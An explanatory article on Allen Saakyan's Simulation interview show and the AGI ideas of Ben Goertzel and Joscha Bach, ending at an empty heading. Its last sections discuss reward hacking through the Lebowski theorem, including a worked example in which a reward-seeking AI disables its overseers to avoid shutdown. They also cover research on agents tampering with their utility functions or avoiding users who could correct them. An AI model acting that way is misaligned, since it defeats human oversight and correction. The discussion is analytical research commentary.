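# Allen Saakyan's Simulation interviews on AGI and the singularity

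## What is Simulation, and who is its host?

Simulation, or the Simulation Series, is a video and podcast interview show that Allen Saakyan founded and hosts. He began it in the late 2010s and had reached interview #592 by the end of 2019. His guests have included neuroscientists, venture capitalists, anthropologists and a priest. A few have worked on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and perform roughly the full range of human intellectual tasks. Two of them, AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Joscha Bach, talked with Saakyan about how machine minds might work and what more capable ones might do.

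### Saakyan and his aims

Saakyan was an entrepreneur before he became an interviewer. He left college after his second year and went to Silicon Valley. Alongside Simulation, he hosted World's Fair, a festival of new technology and talks about the future. He hoped it would revive the international exhibitions of the same name.

In a conversation with Kevin Siskar, who runs the podcast Ambition Today, Saakyan explained why he started Simulation. Each man interviewed the other for his own programme. According to the summary in Ambition Today's *Allen Saakyan's Simulation, Discussing The Future Of Humanity*, Saakyan grew up curious about why so many people took the same path through life, and he set out to help people want to take their own. Simulation was to be a place for humanity's most thought-provoking questions. The two men also discussed mentorship, the need to talk about the future,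 and what the most beautiful thing in the world is. The page quotes one line from the episode, that value depends on "a person's passion to change the world". The speaker is presumably Saakyan, though both men were answering questions.

AI does not come up in that summary. Saakyan said he was interested in people with large ambitions and in what drives them, and AGI researchers fit that description as well as anyone. A technical interviewer, by contrast, invites a researcher in order to scrutinize a design.

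### What an episode is like

Most episodes are a long conversation between Saakyan and one guest. The podcast app Metacast has a *Simulation* page, copied from the show's audio feed, that lists running times for interviews #566 to #592. Of those 27 interviews, 23 last more than an hour. The shortest is 40 minutes, the longest is an hour and 49 minutes, and the median is an hour and 16 minutes.

The guests in that stretch vary widely. They include Edward Boyden, a neuroscientist at MIT (#590), the venture capitalist Jeff Clavier (#577) and Zach Vorhies, a former YouTube engineer who accused Google of censorship (#569). Stanley Krippner, a psychologist and parapsychologist, appears twice. Five guests come from Sioux Falls, South Dakota: a Greek Orthodox priest, the city's director of innovation, a real estate investor, a high school English teacher and the founder of a laser tag and virtual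 reality centre. The show's blurb referred to "the world's greatest minds", but a trip to the city seems a likelier explanation for these five guests.

Saakyan varied the format. His co-producer, Ori Shapira, recorded separate conversations with guests under the title "Ori Exploring", four of which fall between #573 and #578. Episode #571 is a round table. In #584, Tristen Tyler Blake, the guest from the previous episode, interviewed Saakyan for an hour and a quarter. The exchange with Siskar was similar, as was a conversation with Stewart Alsop, host of the podcast Crazy Wisdom, who called it a "dual interview". These swaps suggest that Saakyan saw himself as a participant as much as a host.

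Saakyan also worked with partner organisations, and those interviews tended to be shorter. Metacast's *Simulation* page lists a later run of episodes, #637 to #657, most of them made in partnership with the American Anthropological Association or the New West Summit, a cannabis industry event. Twelve of the 21 guests are anthropologists, and five work in or around the cannabis trade. The median length drops to 51 minutes in these episodes.

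### From building the future to the nature of reality

Saakyan changed how he described the show's purpose, and the boilerplate text under each episode records the changes. An early version appears in *Simulation ft. Siranush*, an undated page from Xapiens, an MIT student club whose co-founder, Siranush Babakhanova, was a guest on the show. In it, Saakyan describes Simulation as "rebirthing the public intellectual" by hosting multidisciplinary minds, and tells the audience to build the future and design "the frameworks and resource flows to maximize human potential".

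By the autumn of 2019 Saakyan had cut this down to a sentence. According to the text under #580, an interview with a radio astronomy engineer, Simulation interviews the greatest minds alive "to inspire you to build the future". Under #581, the interview with the priest, the purpose changes to "to uncover the nature of reality and elevate our planet's consciousness", and this wording recurs in the episodes that follow.

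Metacast dates #580, #581 and 24 other items in the same part of the feed to 30 December 2019. Saakyan's team evidently uploaded a backlog of audio together, so this is the upload date, and the interviews may be weeks or months older. The previous batch is dated 2 November 2019 and includes #567, which still has the line about building the future. The wording therefore probably changed in late 2019, but the feed doesn't show which week.

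Guests were already discussing spiritual subjects before the slogan changed. Sperry Andrews discussed "Global Enlightenment" in #566, and #572 is titled "Fallacious Self". In #579, the second-to-last episode with the old slogan, Seth Kostek talked about quantum mechanics and non-duality, the spiritual teaching that there is no separate self. Later episodes still covered practical subjects, including city data and property investment. The new slogan seems to reflect an interest Saakyan was already pursuing.

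By May 2020 he had turned the mission into three steps: interview smart people, "Synthesize First Principles" and "Elevate Planetary Consciousness". The second step suggests he planned to draw general lessons from the interviews. A three-minute teaser in the same batch of uploads, "Theorizing at Simulation", promised a large project later that year to piece together the most important things the team had learned. Some of the older language remained. A six-minute clip, "Don't Feed Fear", urged listeners to "Build the future rather than dwell on conspiracy", and an eight-minute clip on Elon Musk covered rockets, drone warfare and the speed of innovation.

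The show's spiritual side then grew. On 3 November 2020 Saakyan was a guest of Rupert Spira, an English teacher of non-duality. They talked for an hour and a half about consciousness and whether comparing waking life to a dream helps people investigate what is real. The description of Rupert Spira Podcast's *Episode 14* (2020) introduces Simulation as a YouTube channel about "consciousness, humanity and the nature of reality", with no mention of technology. Non-duality became a regular subject in later Simulation episodes. Saakyan also used the show's feed to announce a move to Austin.

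Bach's interview is #409, so it belongs to the period when Saakyan was still asking guests how to build the future.

### Four terms from the AGI interviews

AGI is the name of both a goal and the research field that pursues it. Milken Institute's *Ben Goertzel*, a speaker biography, describes the field as a branch of AI that aims at thinking machines with general cognitive ability "at the human level and beyond". Metacast's *Creating Benevolent Decentralized AGI, with Ben Goertzel* (2023), which describes an episode of a different podcast, credits Goertzel with popularising the term and defines AGI as a machine with all the cognitive abilities of an adult human. By that definition, a system could outdo most people at most tasks and still not qualify because it lacked one or two ordinary abilities. This is one reason why people who agree on what a machine can do may disagree on whether it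 counts as AGI. AGI is contrasted with narrow AI, such as a program that can only play chess.

Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every field. AGI does not imply superintelligence by definition, but the usual argument for expecting it to lead there goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. He reasoned in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at every such task could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. How far and how fast that would go depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find.

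The singularity is a predicted point at which AI drives change too fast for people to foresee or follow. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, brought the idea to a wide audience in 1993, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil later predicted it would happen in 2045. A person can expect AGI and still doubt the singularity, because the time needed to run experiments and build factories could slow the process however clever the machines are. Goertzel's company, SingularityNET, is named after the idea.

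Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and fixed intelligence. This is a claim about what people should do, so whether it is right doesn't depend on any forecast about AI. People who hold this view often believe such forecasts too. Goertzel chairs Humanity+, a nonprofit that began as the World Transhumanist Association. Babakhanova's club at MIT, Xapiens, focused on human enhancement and brain-machine interfaces, which connect the nervous system to a computer.

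### The size of the catalogue and what survives of it

A copy of the feed saved in November 2025 contains 1,172 items, and the numbered episodes run past #820. Much of the difference is clips, trailers and other unnumbered pieces. Six of the 27 items in the May 2020 batch, for example, are unnumbered, including a 57-minute documentary about Jeffrey Epstein.

AGI takes up very little of Simulation. Among the 48 interviews numbered #566 to #592 and #637 to #657, no title mentions it. The closest are the interview with Vorhies, on what its title calls "AI Censorship", and #583 with Blake, who founded the Machine Learning Society. Both ranges come after the interview with Bach, and one includes many anthropologists, so they may understate how often AGI came up in earlier years. Even so, a dozen interviews on AGI would be less than 1.5 per cent of the numbered episodes. Goertzel and Bach were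 unusual guests, and their views don't show what Simulation's guests in general believed.

For most episodes, the written record is a one-paragraph description that gives the guest's biography and links but covers very little of the conversation. Some episodes also have show notes, a timestamped summary that paraphrases the conversation and sometimes quotes it. The notes for Bach's interview survive in *Simulation #409 Dr. Joscha Bach*, a repost by the nonprofit Lifeboat Foundation. They are among the more detailed, with 43 entries for about 98 minutes.

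Even these notes are sparse on important points. At 53 minutes and 24 seconds, they record a question about who is in charge of a superintelligence, followed by the fragments "single mind", "which kind of system" and "sane/insane implementation". The next entry comes almost six and a half minutes later. Bach presumably answered in that time, but the fragments do not convey his answer. The note-taker also made mistakes. For example, the next entry begins with "Precepts" in a passage about how patterns become perceptions, where Bach almost certainly said "percepts", the things a mind perceives.

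Without the recordings, a reader can establish which subjects came up, in what order, and some of the phrases the note-taker thought worth keeping. The reader can't be sure of the exact wording of a claim, any qualifications the guest attached to it, or whether Saakyan pressed the point. Quotation marks in the notes are good evidence that someone said something close to those words, but weaker evidence of who said them.

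## How did Ben Goertzel expect AGI to be built, and what would follow?

Ben Goertzel expected AGI to come from several kinds of AI sharing one memory, and he doubted that scaling up any single method would be enough. He thought that once a machine reached human-level intelligence, it would redesign itself and far surpass people within a few years. He isn't among the guests in the parts of the Simulation feed that Metacast lists, and no transcript or show notes of his conversation with Saakyan have turned up, so this account relies on interviews he gave elsewhere.

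In July 2018 Goertzel was the first guest of the AGI Podcast (2018), whose hosts admired his commitment to a positive singularity. A year later he discussed his work with the podcaster Jim Rutt, as recorded in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 3*. In June 2020 he talked for almost four hours on Lex Fridman's podcast, including 49 minutes on OpenCog, his software for building AGI, and 24 minutes on SingularityNET, his marketplace for AI services, according to the chapter list. His fullest recent statement is a 2026 debate with Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates and fears that AI will wipe people out. Shapira published the whole transcript in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*.

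### OpenCog: several methods, one memory

Goertzel began writing AI programs as a teenager, on an Atari 400 with 16 kilobytes of memory, but they didn't work. He told Shapira the failures taught him that people don't solve problems the way they think they do. He took a doctorate in mathematics because he found the AI of the time dull, and in 2001 he founded the company Novamente, according to Voices in AI's *A Conversation with Ben Goertzel*. OpenCog grew out of Novamente's software. It is a cognitive architecture, a design for the parts of a whole mind and how they interact.

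The central component is the Atomspace, which stores knowledge as a graph of "atoms". Some atoms stand for things or concepts, such as "novel" or "library book", and others are links between them. Links can also connect other links, so the graph can hold rules, small programs and statements about other statements. Atoms also carry numbers, including a pair that gives a statement's strength (roughly, how often it holds) and how much confidence the evidence for it justifies.

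Several methods then read from the Atomspace and write back to it. One is Probabilistic Logic Networks, or PLN, which draws conclusions from uncertain statements. Its deduction rule estimates how often things of type A are also of type C, using what the system knows about some type B in between:

s(AC) = s(AB)s(BC) + (1 − s(AB)) × (s(C) − s(B)s(BC)) / (1 − s(B))

Here s(AB) is the share of As that are Bs, s(BC) is the share of Bs that are Cs, and s(B) and s(C) are the shares of Bs and Cs among everything in the collection.

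Suppose a library holds 1,000 books, of which 300 are novels, so s(B) is 0.3. Readers borrowed 400 of the books last year, so s(C) is 0.4. They borrowed 270 of the 300 novels, so s(BC) is 0.9. One family donated 100 of the library's books, and 80 of those are novels, so s(AB) is 0.8. Nobody has recorded how many of the donated books readers borrowed.

The first part of the rule covers the gifts that are novels and gives 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The second part uses the borrowing rate of books that aren't novels. Readers borrowed 130 of those 700 books, so the rate is (0.4 − 0.27) / 0.7, or about 0.186. Multiplying this by 0.2, the share of gifts that aren't novels, gives about 0.037. The total is about 0.757, so the system would estimate that readers borrowed about 76 of the 100 gifts.

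The rule follows from ordinary probability theory plus an assumption that, among novels and among other books, those from this family are as likely to be borrowed as the rest. If the family's novels are all in a language that few local readers know, 76 is far too high. A low confidence value can show that the system has little evidence, but it can't correct a false assumption, and many small errors can add up over a long chain of such steps.

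OpenCog's evolutionary part learns programs by keeping a population of small ones, scoring each on a task, and making new variants of the best. In the library, the task might be to predict from a book's record whether anyone will borrow it. After many rounds, the population might include a program that picks out short, recent books with a sequel.

Attention allocation determines what the other methods work on. A large Atomspace allows far more possible inferences than any computer can make, so OpenCog runs something like an internal economy. Atoms gain importance when they help with a task and gradually lose it while they stay in focus. An atom's short-term importance determines how much processing it gets, and its long-term importance determines whether it stays in memory.

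Each method tends to get stuck in a search that grows too fast. Goertzel thought the others could get it unstuck, and he called this "cognitive synergy." For example, a logic engine may have thousands of facts about books but no way to tell which ones to combine. The evolved program gives it a useful new category, which goes into the Atomspace as an atom, and the logic engine can then reason about what else is true of books in that category. Logic can also rule out candidate programs before the evolutionary part tests them.

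The idea is reasonable, but it is a bet about engineering and doesn't follow from the mathematics of any one part. Methods that share a memory can also pass their mistakes to each other through it. A good test would compare the combined system with its separate parts on hard, varied tasks and see whether its advantage grows as the tasks get harder. Goertzel's remarks suggest that the gain was slow to come. He told Shapira that a 2026 prototype was the first practical system in his AGI career to show far more ability than he thought he had put in. That prototype contained a large language model, a neural network that learns by predicting text.

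He also thought that an AGI would need an upbringing. The notes to a 2023 interview, which Metacast reproduces, describe a plan to start with a baby-like AI and raise it as people raise children, in virtual reality or in a robot body. This was one reason he worked with David Hanson, whose company made the humanoid robot Sophia. In the debate with Shapira, he offered the same idea as his answer to the problem of giving AI good values.

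### From OpenCog to Hyperon

Goertzel has since moved to a successor system, OpenCog Hyperon, which is meant to run the old ideas at a much larger scale. In UX Magazine's *Decentralized AI Is the Future*, he describes it as a framework for "neural-symbolic-evolutionary" AI, meaning that it still combines neural networks, logic and evolved programs. He told Shapira that by 2026 his team had spent three years on infrastructure that now basically worked, and was starting to rebuild a couple of decades of prototypes on top of it.

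Goertzel's plan includes language models. He was already discussing how to combine them with other approaches in April 2023, according to TWIML AI's *Are Large Language Models a Path to AGI?* (2023). By 2026 he placed himself between people who consider language models a detour and people who think larger ones, with a few additions, will be enough. In his plan, a separate reasoning and motivation system would consult a language model as an "amazing knowledge oracle."

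Goertzel said language models are bad at checking ideas against reality and at remembering events over long periods. He also complained that they stop learning when training ends, because companies freeze a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) and sell the frozen version. A model that kept training on new material would tend to lose old skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. He called the models derivative, saying they recombine "in a shallow way" what engineers have fed them.

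The last complaint, about shallow recombination, has held up worst. By December 2026, AI systems built around language models had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and they often finished software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Shallow recombination is a poor description of a proof that generations of mathematicians had failed to find. The strongest public models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and all grew out of language models. OpenCog did not lead to anything comparable.

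Goertzel has a fair reply, which he had already given Shapira. Companies now sell language models wrapped in loops with external memory, code interpreters and programs that verify proofs, and these supply the contact with reality that the model lacks. He pointed to an accidental leak of some 600,000 lines of code from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, as proof of how much hand-written software surrounds the model. Mixing methods did turn out to matter, but in the successful products the language model does most of the thinking and the other parts support it, while Goertzel had wanted almost the opposite.

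His 2026 prototype, OmegaClaw, tests a version of his arrangement. It imitates OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model act on a user's behalf over the internet. Patrick Hammer, a researcher at SingularityNET, wrote the agent part in a couple of hundred lines of MeTTa, Hyperon's own programming language. He gave it an Atomspace as its memory, where it records what it did, why, and what the user said. If a user suggests a change to its memory or reasoning, OmegaClaw will rewrite its own code during the conversation.

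Goertzel found OmegaClaw quite different to talk to, though he admitted the difference might not show up on benchmarks. His evidence was mostly his and his team's impressions. A standard comparison would have helped, such as giving it and an ordinary agent the same language model and the same month-long research project.

He also wants to change how neural networks learn. Nearly all of them use backpropagation, which measures the error in the final output and works backwards through the network to adjust every weight. He favours predictive coding, in which each layer predicts the activity of a neighbouring layer and adjusts itself to reduce its own errors. Because the adjustments are local, he hopes that a network could keep learning while people use it. His team has written a framework called FabricPC to try this at scale. Researchers have studied predictive coding on small networks for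 years, but he has yet to show that it can match backpropagation on very large ones.

### His dates, and what comes after AGI

Around 2007 Goertzel gave several talks under the title "Human Level AGI in 10 Years If We Really, Really Try". Shapira suggested that this was about a decade too early. Goertzel answered that the condition wasn't met, because nobody with real money tried until ChatGPT appeared. Spending on AI did jump afterwards, which partly supports him, but a forecast with that condition is almost impossible to refute. The money also went to a different design from his, so the success of language models doesn't show that OpenCog would have worked by 2017 with the same funds.

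His later dates have been steadier. According to SuperDataScience's *The (Short) Path to Artificial General Intelligence, with Dr. Ben Goertzel* (2023), he thought in July 2023 that AGI could be three to seven years away, which means between mid-2026 and mid-2030. In 2026 he told Shapira that 2029 was still a good estimate, with 2027 and 2032 as plausible early and late dates. In about three years, the range had moved later by a year or two. He took the 2029 figure from Ray Kurzweil, who predicted it in 2005 by plotting the growth of computing power against an estimate of how much computing the brain does.

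As of December 2026, that forecast looks reasonable and perhaps a little late. The AI Futures Project, whose AI 2027 scenario came up in the debate, published a *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. All its authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless development was deliberately and substantially slowed. That capability is narrower than AGI in Goertzel's sense, but it matters most for his account of what happens next.

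Goertzel parts company with Kurzweil after 2029, because he doesn't think the singularity will take until 2045. He expects AI significantly above human level within six to 12 months of the first AGI, and AI far above it one or two years later. He gave Shapira his reasons in some detail:

- A human-level AGI could rewrite its own software. Today's software is wasteful, so he would expect it to run ten to a hundred times more efficiently on the same machines.
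- It could adjust existing chip factories to make chips that suit it better. That might bring another factor of about a hundred after a year or two.
- Somewhere along the way it might invent an entirely new kind of hardware.

The software and chip gains multiply to a combined gain of between 1,000 and 10,000 times. Goertzel thought only the machine's own caution would stretch the first jump from a week to months, as a person might hesitate before taking a soldering iron to their own brain.

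The weak point is the step from efficiency to intelligence. A ten-thousandfold gain would let an AGI run many more copies of itself or think much faster. Whether it would also think better depends on how much its abilities improve with more computing power, and Goertzel gave no estimate of that. Changing a chip factory also takes time, however fast the AGI thinks. But some of the process may not have to wait for AGI, since AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research.

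Goertzel has no doubt that intelligence can exceed the human level. He argued that evolution made the cheetah fast, but nobody thinks it runs as fast as physics allows, and that the limits on how much information matter can process lie many orders of magnitude beyond the brain. He hopes superintelligence would cure ageing and end scarcity. He also thinks that without it, people may destroy themselves through nuclear war or new weapons. When Shapira asked for his probability of doom, Goertzel offered pi per cent and said nobody had a rational way to estimate it.

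### SingularityNET and the case for spreading control

Goertzel founded SingularityNET in 2017 so that no single company or government would own AGI. A developer puts an AI service on the network, say one that translates documents, and sets a price. A customer pays for it with the network's digital token. The customer can be another program. For example, an AI that writes market reports could pay for the translation service, then pay for a third service to draw charts. A blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together, records the payments, so the trade doesn't depend on a central operator.

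Goertzel told Shapira that the idea of AI programs paying each other sounded fanciful in 2017 but now seems ordinary. SingularityNET first called its token AGI, then in 2024 merged it with the tokens of two other projects to form one called ASI, short for artificial superintelligence. ASI's total market value was $541 million at the time of the debate. Goertzel joked that "hype goes faster than technology".

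Goertzel favours decentralisation because he worries less about a mature superintelligence than about the period between the first human-level AGI and superintelligence, when people can still direct the machines towards their own ends. He would rather see many groups in every country with such machines than a few large ones under Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Rival states would also push their systems to improve themselves as fast as possible, leaving the systems less time to check their changes.

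He predicts that a "mindplex" will follow, something between a society and a single mind. AI systems could exchange parts of their memories directly, while people rely on speech and email, so the systems could coordinate far better. He argues that cooperation solves more problems than conflict does. He seems to have made a similar argument in January 2026, when The Jim Rutt Show interviewed him about his world view. The notes for that interview list the efficiency of agents that trust each other as a reason to expect superintelligence to be good.

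That argument doesn't cover how AIs would treat people, since a group of AIs could cooperate well with each other and have no use for humanity. When Shapira asked about this, Goertzel agreed that a mindplex could be malevolent. He expects a kind one only if its members start out caring about people and other sentient beings. People's protection would therefore depend on those starting values, which decentralisation doesn't supply.

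Open development may even make them harder to secure. If the code of an early AGI is free to download, anyone can remove the part that makes it care, and nobody can recall the copies. Shapira asked how a balance would hold when so many players had superhuman AI, and whether one of them might try to conquer the rest. Goertzel thought a rogue system was more likely before superintelligence than after it, but the earlier period is when he wants control spread most widely. He answered that the realistic alternative is worse, because he sees no prospect of a benevolent world government that manages AGI for everyone. This is a political judgement, and a reader who trusts large, regulated companies more than he does will disagree.

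His enthusiasm for speed also depends on who is ahead. Shapira asked whether he would turn an imaginary dial that halved the time every group needed for its next breakthrough. Goertzel said he would, because he expected to reach AGI before the large companies and the Chinese government anyway. If he is wrong, turning the dial would bring forward the centralised AGI he fears, and the state of the field in December 2026 does little to support his optimism.

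He knows he can't match the companies' budgets. His newest organisation, OpenBGI (for "open beneficial general intelligence"), has a commercial arm and a nonprofit arm, with agreements meant to stop the first from pushing out the second once AGI arrives. He hopes to win as Linux did, through volunteers and shared code, and to borrow computing power from people's phones and laptops. But Linux programmers could do useful work on ordinary computers, whereas training a leading AI model takes very large data centres, and slow home connections make it hard to spread that work over millions of devices.

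### Does intelligence bring good values?

Shapira based his main objection on the orthogonality thesis, the idea that a mind can combine any level of intelligence with almost any goal. If that is right, a superintelligence won't become kind just because it is intelligent. Goertzel called the thesis "a very dishonest and misleading idea", but when Shapira separated the claims, he accepted that an extremely intelligent system with terrible values is probably possible. He was less sure that such systems make up a large share of all possible minds. He said the important question is which minds people will actually build, and that nobody builds a mind at random. As an example, he said a random child wouldn't love him, but his own children do because he raised them in a particular way.

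Shapira replied that it was hard to tell how much of a child's compassion was innate. This is the strongest reply to the comparison, because parents rely on evolved instincts, and a machine has none unless engineers add them. Goertzel agreed that the capacity for compassion has to be built in. He would make compassion one of the system's top goals, design the system to understand itself and others, and then raise it by working with it on useful projects. He thought this was about as hard as other major feats of engineering, and that the real obstacles were money and politics.

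Shapira also argued that AI systems are getting better at achieving goals, and that everyone lives on the same game board, so one agent's success can mean another's defeat. Goertzel called this a childish way to see the universe. He said a superintelligence would care no more about winning than he cares about beating his five-year-old daughter at tag. But people have often harmed animals they neither competed with nor cared about, by building on the land where the animals lived. An AI could harm people in the same way while pursuing something that neither man can imagine.

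Goertzel told Shapira that he had a reasonably rigorous mathematical argument that an AI with the right design and compassionate values would probably keep those values as it rewrote itself. He had also tried to show that an AI with nasty values would become compassionate, but had failed. This is a large concession, because it means a good outcome depends on whoever builds the first AGI getting its values right.

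The proof also doesn't cover the dangerous period, when an AGI is barely at human level. It works for a system with enormous resources, which can simulate the effects of a change before making it. An early AGI couldn't do that, and Goertzel said he had no proof for that case. He also believes that any complex mind will seek to grow beyond what it was, in directions its makers can't predict, and that attempts to hold it to fixed rules will fail. He may be right that compassion would survive such growth when other constraints wouldn't, but he hasn't yet proved it for the first AGIs.

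So Goertzel relies on experiment for early systems. OmegaClaw sometimes misread what a user wanted and did the wrong thing, and occasionally it rewrote its own code so badly that it stopped working. His team changed the design so that OmegaClaw clones itself and tries each modification on the clone first. This catches changes that break the program, but a change that shifts its goals slightly and leaves it working would be much harder to spot. When he spoke to Shapira, his team had not yet added the goal system that is supposed to include compassion. He expected to have it by the end of the summer and to begin testing in the autumn of 2026.

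## What did Joscha Bach say about machine minds and superintelligence?

Joscha Bach described the mind as a model that the brain builds to regulate the body, and the self as a character in that model. He concluded that "only a simulation can be conscious", so a machine could be conscious if it ran the right kind of simulation. He also thought a superintelligence would rather tamper with its own rewards than work hard for them.

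These ideas come from the show notes to interview #409, "Conscious Machines", which Lifeboat Foundation reposted without the interview's date. The interview probably took place in 2019, though late 2018 is possible. It must predate November 2019, when #567 was already in the feed. The notes introduce Bach as vice president of research at the AI Foundation, a job he still had in mid-2020, when he appeared on Lex Fridman Podcast's *Joscha Bach*. He had been at Harvard when he first tweeted the joke about lazy superintelligence that he repeated to Saakyan.

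### A world built from patterns

According to the notes, Bach described a model as variables and the relationships between them, with probabilities that help it converge on the truth. Neurons find patterns in what reaches the senses, then patterns among those patterns. For example, a brain might turn changes in air pressure into tones, combine the tones into a voice, and recognize the voice as a friend calling from the next room. All the senses build up layers like this until they form a single model of the world.

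On this view, people never perceive the physical world directly. Bach later told Rutt, in *EP 334 Worldviews*, that the brain works much like a computer game engine, filling its world with objects, colours and meanings, such as the sadness in a face. He said the brain adds even the feeling that things are real, as it does in dreams.

### Needs that compete

In Bach's account, reasons to act come from needs. According to the notes, he said that needs "coexist and compete" rather than form a hierarchy. This contradicts the popular version of Abraham Maslow's pyramid, in which people see to food and safety before friendship or achievement. Two minutes later, the notes include the line "the shape of your soul is the hierarchy of your purposes". Presumably he meant that people do rank the longer-term aims they build on their needs.

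Bach had already put competing needs into software with MicroPsi, a cognitive architecture that builds on a theory by the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner. Bach's *Functional Modeling of Personality Properties Based on Motivational Traits* (2012) describes three groups of needs. The physiological needs include food, water and avoiding injury. The social needs are acceptance by others and living up to one's own norms, and the cognitive needs are competence, certainty and a sense of order. An agent stays alive because it eats and avoids injury, not because it has a separate need to survive.

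Each need is like a tank that slowly empties, and has a weight for how much it matters. In a later version of MicroPsi, the strength of an urge is:

urge = weight × (1 − level)²

A full tank has a level of 1. Suppose an agent's food tank is at 0.5 and has a weight of 1, while its tank for company is at 0.1 and has a weight of 0.5. The urge to eat is 1 × 0.5² = 0.25, and the urge for company is 0.5 × 0.9² = 0.405. The agent has a stronger urge to find company, even though it is hungry and food has twice the weight. If an hour with friends raises the second tank to 0.6, the urge for company drops to 0.08 and the urge to eat becomes stronger. MicroPsi also accounts for how little time is left to meet a need, and it uses a threshold to stop the agent from constantly switching between goals.

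The agent gets a pleasure signal when a need is met and a displeasure signal when it is frustrated, and it learns from both. Bach proposed that different settings for these needs would produce different personalities. An agent whose competence and certainty drain quickly, and fall sharply after a failure, would be anxious. As of 2012, he had run this only in simple simulations, so the match with human personality was still a hypothesis.

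MicroPsi's main contribution was to explain where an agent's goals come from. In his slides, Bach (2015) complained that older architectures tend to treat thinking as isolated problem solving. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025), which proposes an approach to AGI, credits MicroPsi with the most detailed treatment of goals among the architectures it compares. Goertzel's OpenCog architecture used a version of MicroPsi's motivation system.

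### The self as a character

The brain's model of the world also has to include the creature whose needs it serves. According to the notes, "you and me are characters in a multimedia novel being authored by the brain". If someone burns a hand, the brain writes pain into the character's story, and the organism pulls the hand away.

Bach concluded from this that whatever is conscious is part of a simulation. He reasoned that neurons pass signals but don't feel anything, while feelings happen to an observer who exists only in the model. IAI's speaker page *Joscha Bach* quotes a fuller version: "Consciousness is a simulated property of the simulated self." The simulation he meant is the model in each person's head, which is different from the idea that the universe runs on somebody's computer.

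The weakest step is the claim that the observer exists only in the model. A critic can agree that the brain models itself and still think that the living brain feels, while the model only describes it.

If Bach is right, a conscious machine needs more than skill. It would have to build a unified world from its senses, have needs that make things in that world matter to it, and notice that it is perceiving, which Bach calls second-order perception. He told Rutt that a Waymo driverless car is highly intelligent but not conscious. In an interview with Intel, he said that a person can be conscious without a self, as in dreams. This seems to conflict with his statement about the simulated self, but his theory can allow for it if the observer in the model doesn't need a name or a life story.

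The machine would also need something to direct its attention. At about 72 minutes, the notes mention the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. According to Closer to Truth's *Bach's Cortical Conductor Theory*, Bach thinks this region and two others probably act as a conductor, directing attention through links to most of the brain. MicroPsi met only some of these requirements. Its agents had needs and directed their attention, but they had no changing model of themselves through which to notice their own feelings, so they weren't conscious by Bach's standard.

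### The Lebowski theorem

Near the end of the interview, Bach brought up what he calls the Lebowski theorem, which holds that no superintelligent system will do anything "harder than hacking its own reward function", the rule that scores its behaviour. According to the blog post *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*, he first posted it as a tongue-in-cheek tweet. The post contrasts it with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Bach's AI would change itself until it no longer cared about paperclips, then relax like the Dude in the film *The Big Lebowski*. Stanisław Lem, a Polish writer Bach read as a boy, had a similar idea in a 1971 novel, in which clever machines look for a way out of their work whenever that is easier than doing it.

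The theorem is an informal argument, and it depends on four assumptions:

- The system wants the reward itself, whatever its makers meant the reward to measure.
- It can find and change the mechanism that produces the reward.
- It prefers the cheaper of two ways to get the same reward.
- The hack pays as well as the task and keeps on paying.

Suppose a task takes 10 units of effort, a hack takes 1, and both bring a reward worth 20. After subtracting the effort, the system gains 10 from the task and 19 from the hack, so it chooses the hack.

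The last assumption may not hold, because engineers may switch off a machine that has stopped working. If the system has only a 40 per cent chance of keeping its hacked reward, the hack is worth 0.4 × 20 − 1 = 7, and the task is the better choice. But if another 5 units of effort would stop anyone from switching it off, the hack is worth 20 − 1 − 5 = 14. The system's best plan then includes disabling the people in charge, so a system that seeks only easy rewards could still be dangerous.

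The main objection is that an agent can judge a hack by the goals it has now. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical AI that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it replace its utility function, which scores outcomes, with one that always returns 1, the highest possible score. The agent adds up the scores it expects at future steps, multiplying by γ, a number between 0 and 1, one more time for each later step, so that later steps count for less.

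Everitt and colleagues call an agent "hedonistic" if it scores each future step with whatever function it will have by then. After the hack, it expects:

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.9, the total is 10. No step can score more than 1, so no way of playing chess can earn a higher total. Everitt and colleagues proved that the hack is optimal for this agent, much as Bach would predict.

A "realistic" agent foresees the same change but scores the future with its present function, and it predicts that after the hack it would have no reason to play well. If it expects to average 0.6 a step by playing on and 0.1 after the hack, the totals over ten steps are 6 and 1, so it leaves the function alone. In the same way, a father might refuse a pill that would make him perfectly happy but indifferent to his children. Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent of this kind makes only changes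 that are harmless by its original goal. Hibbard had proved a weaker version in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011).

This refutes the theorem as a claim about every possible superintelligence. Bach may have had an answer for the human case. The notes include the suggestion that human motivation may come "wrapped up in a big ball of stupid" to stop people from tinkering with it. People would then keep their goals because they can't change them. But people already know about drugs that produce intense pleasure, and many still choose harder goals.

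Everitt and colleagues note in a footnote that the proof doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chess program to make it report false wins, a gap that helps Bach's case. An agent that cares about chess would have no reason to do that, but one that only wants a high reward would. *The Lebowski Theorem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, attributes a similar reply to Bach's defenders: why would a machine care about the real goal when its makers reward it for a proxy? So whether Bach is right about a particular system depends on what it learned to want in training.

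An agent that protects its goals is also hard to correct. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a toy world in which such an agent avoids the user, who could change its reward function, and keeps collecting rocks.

### Reward hacking in trained models

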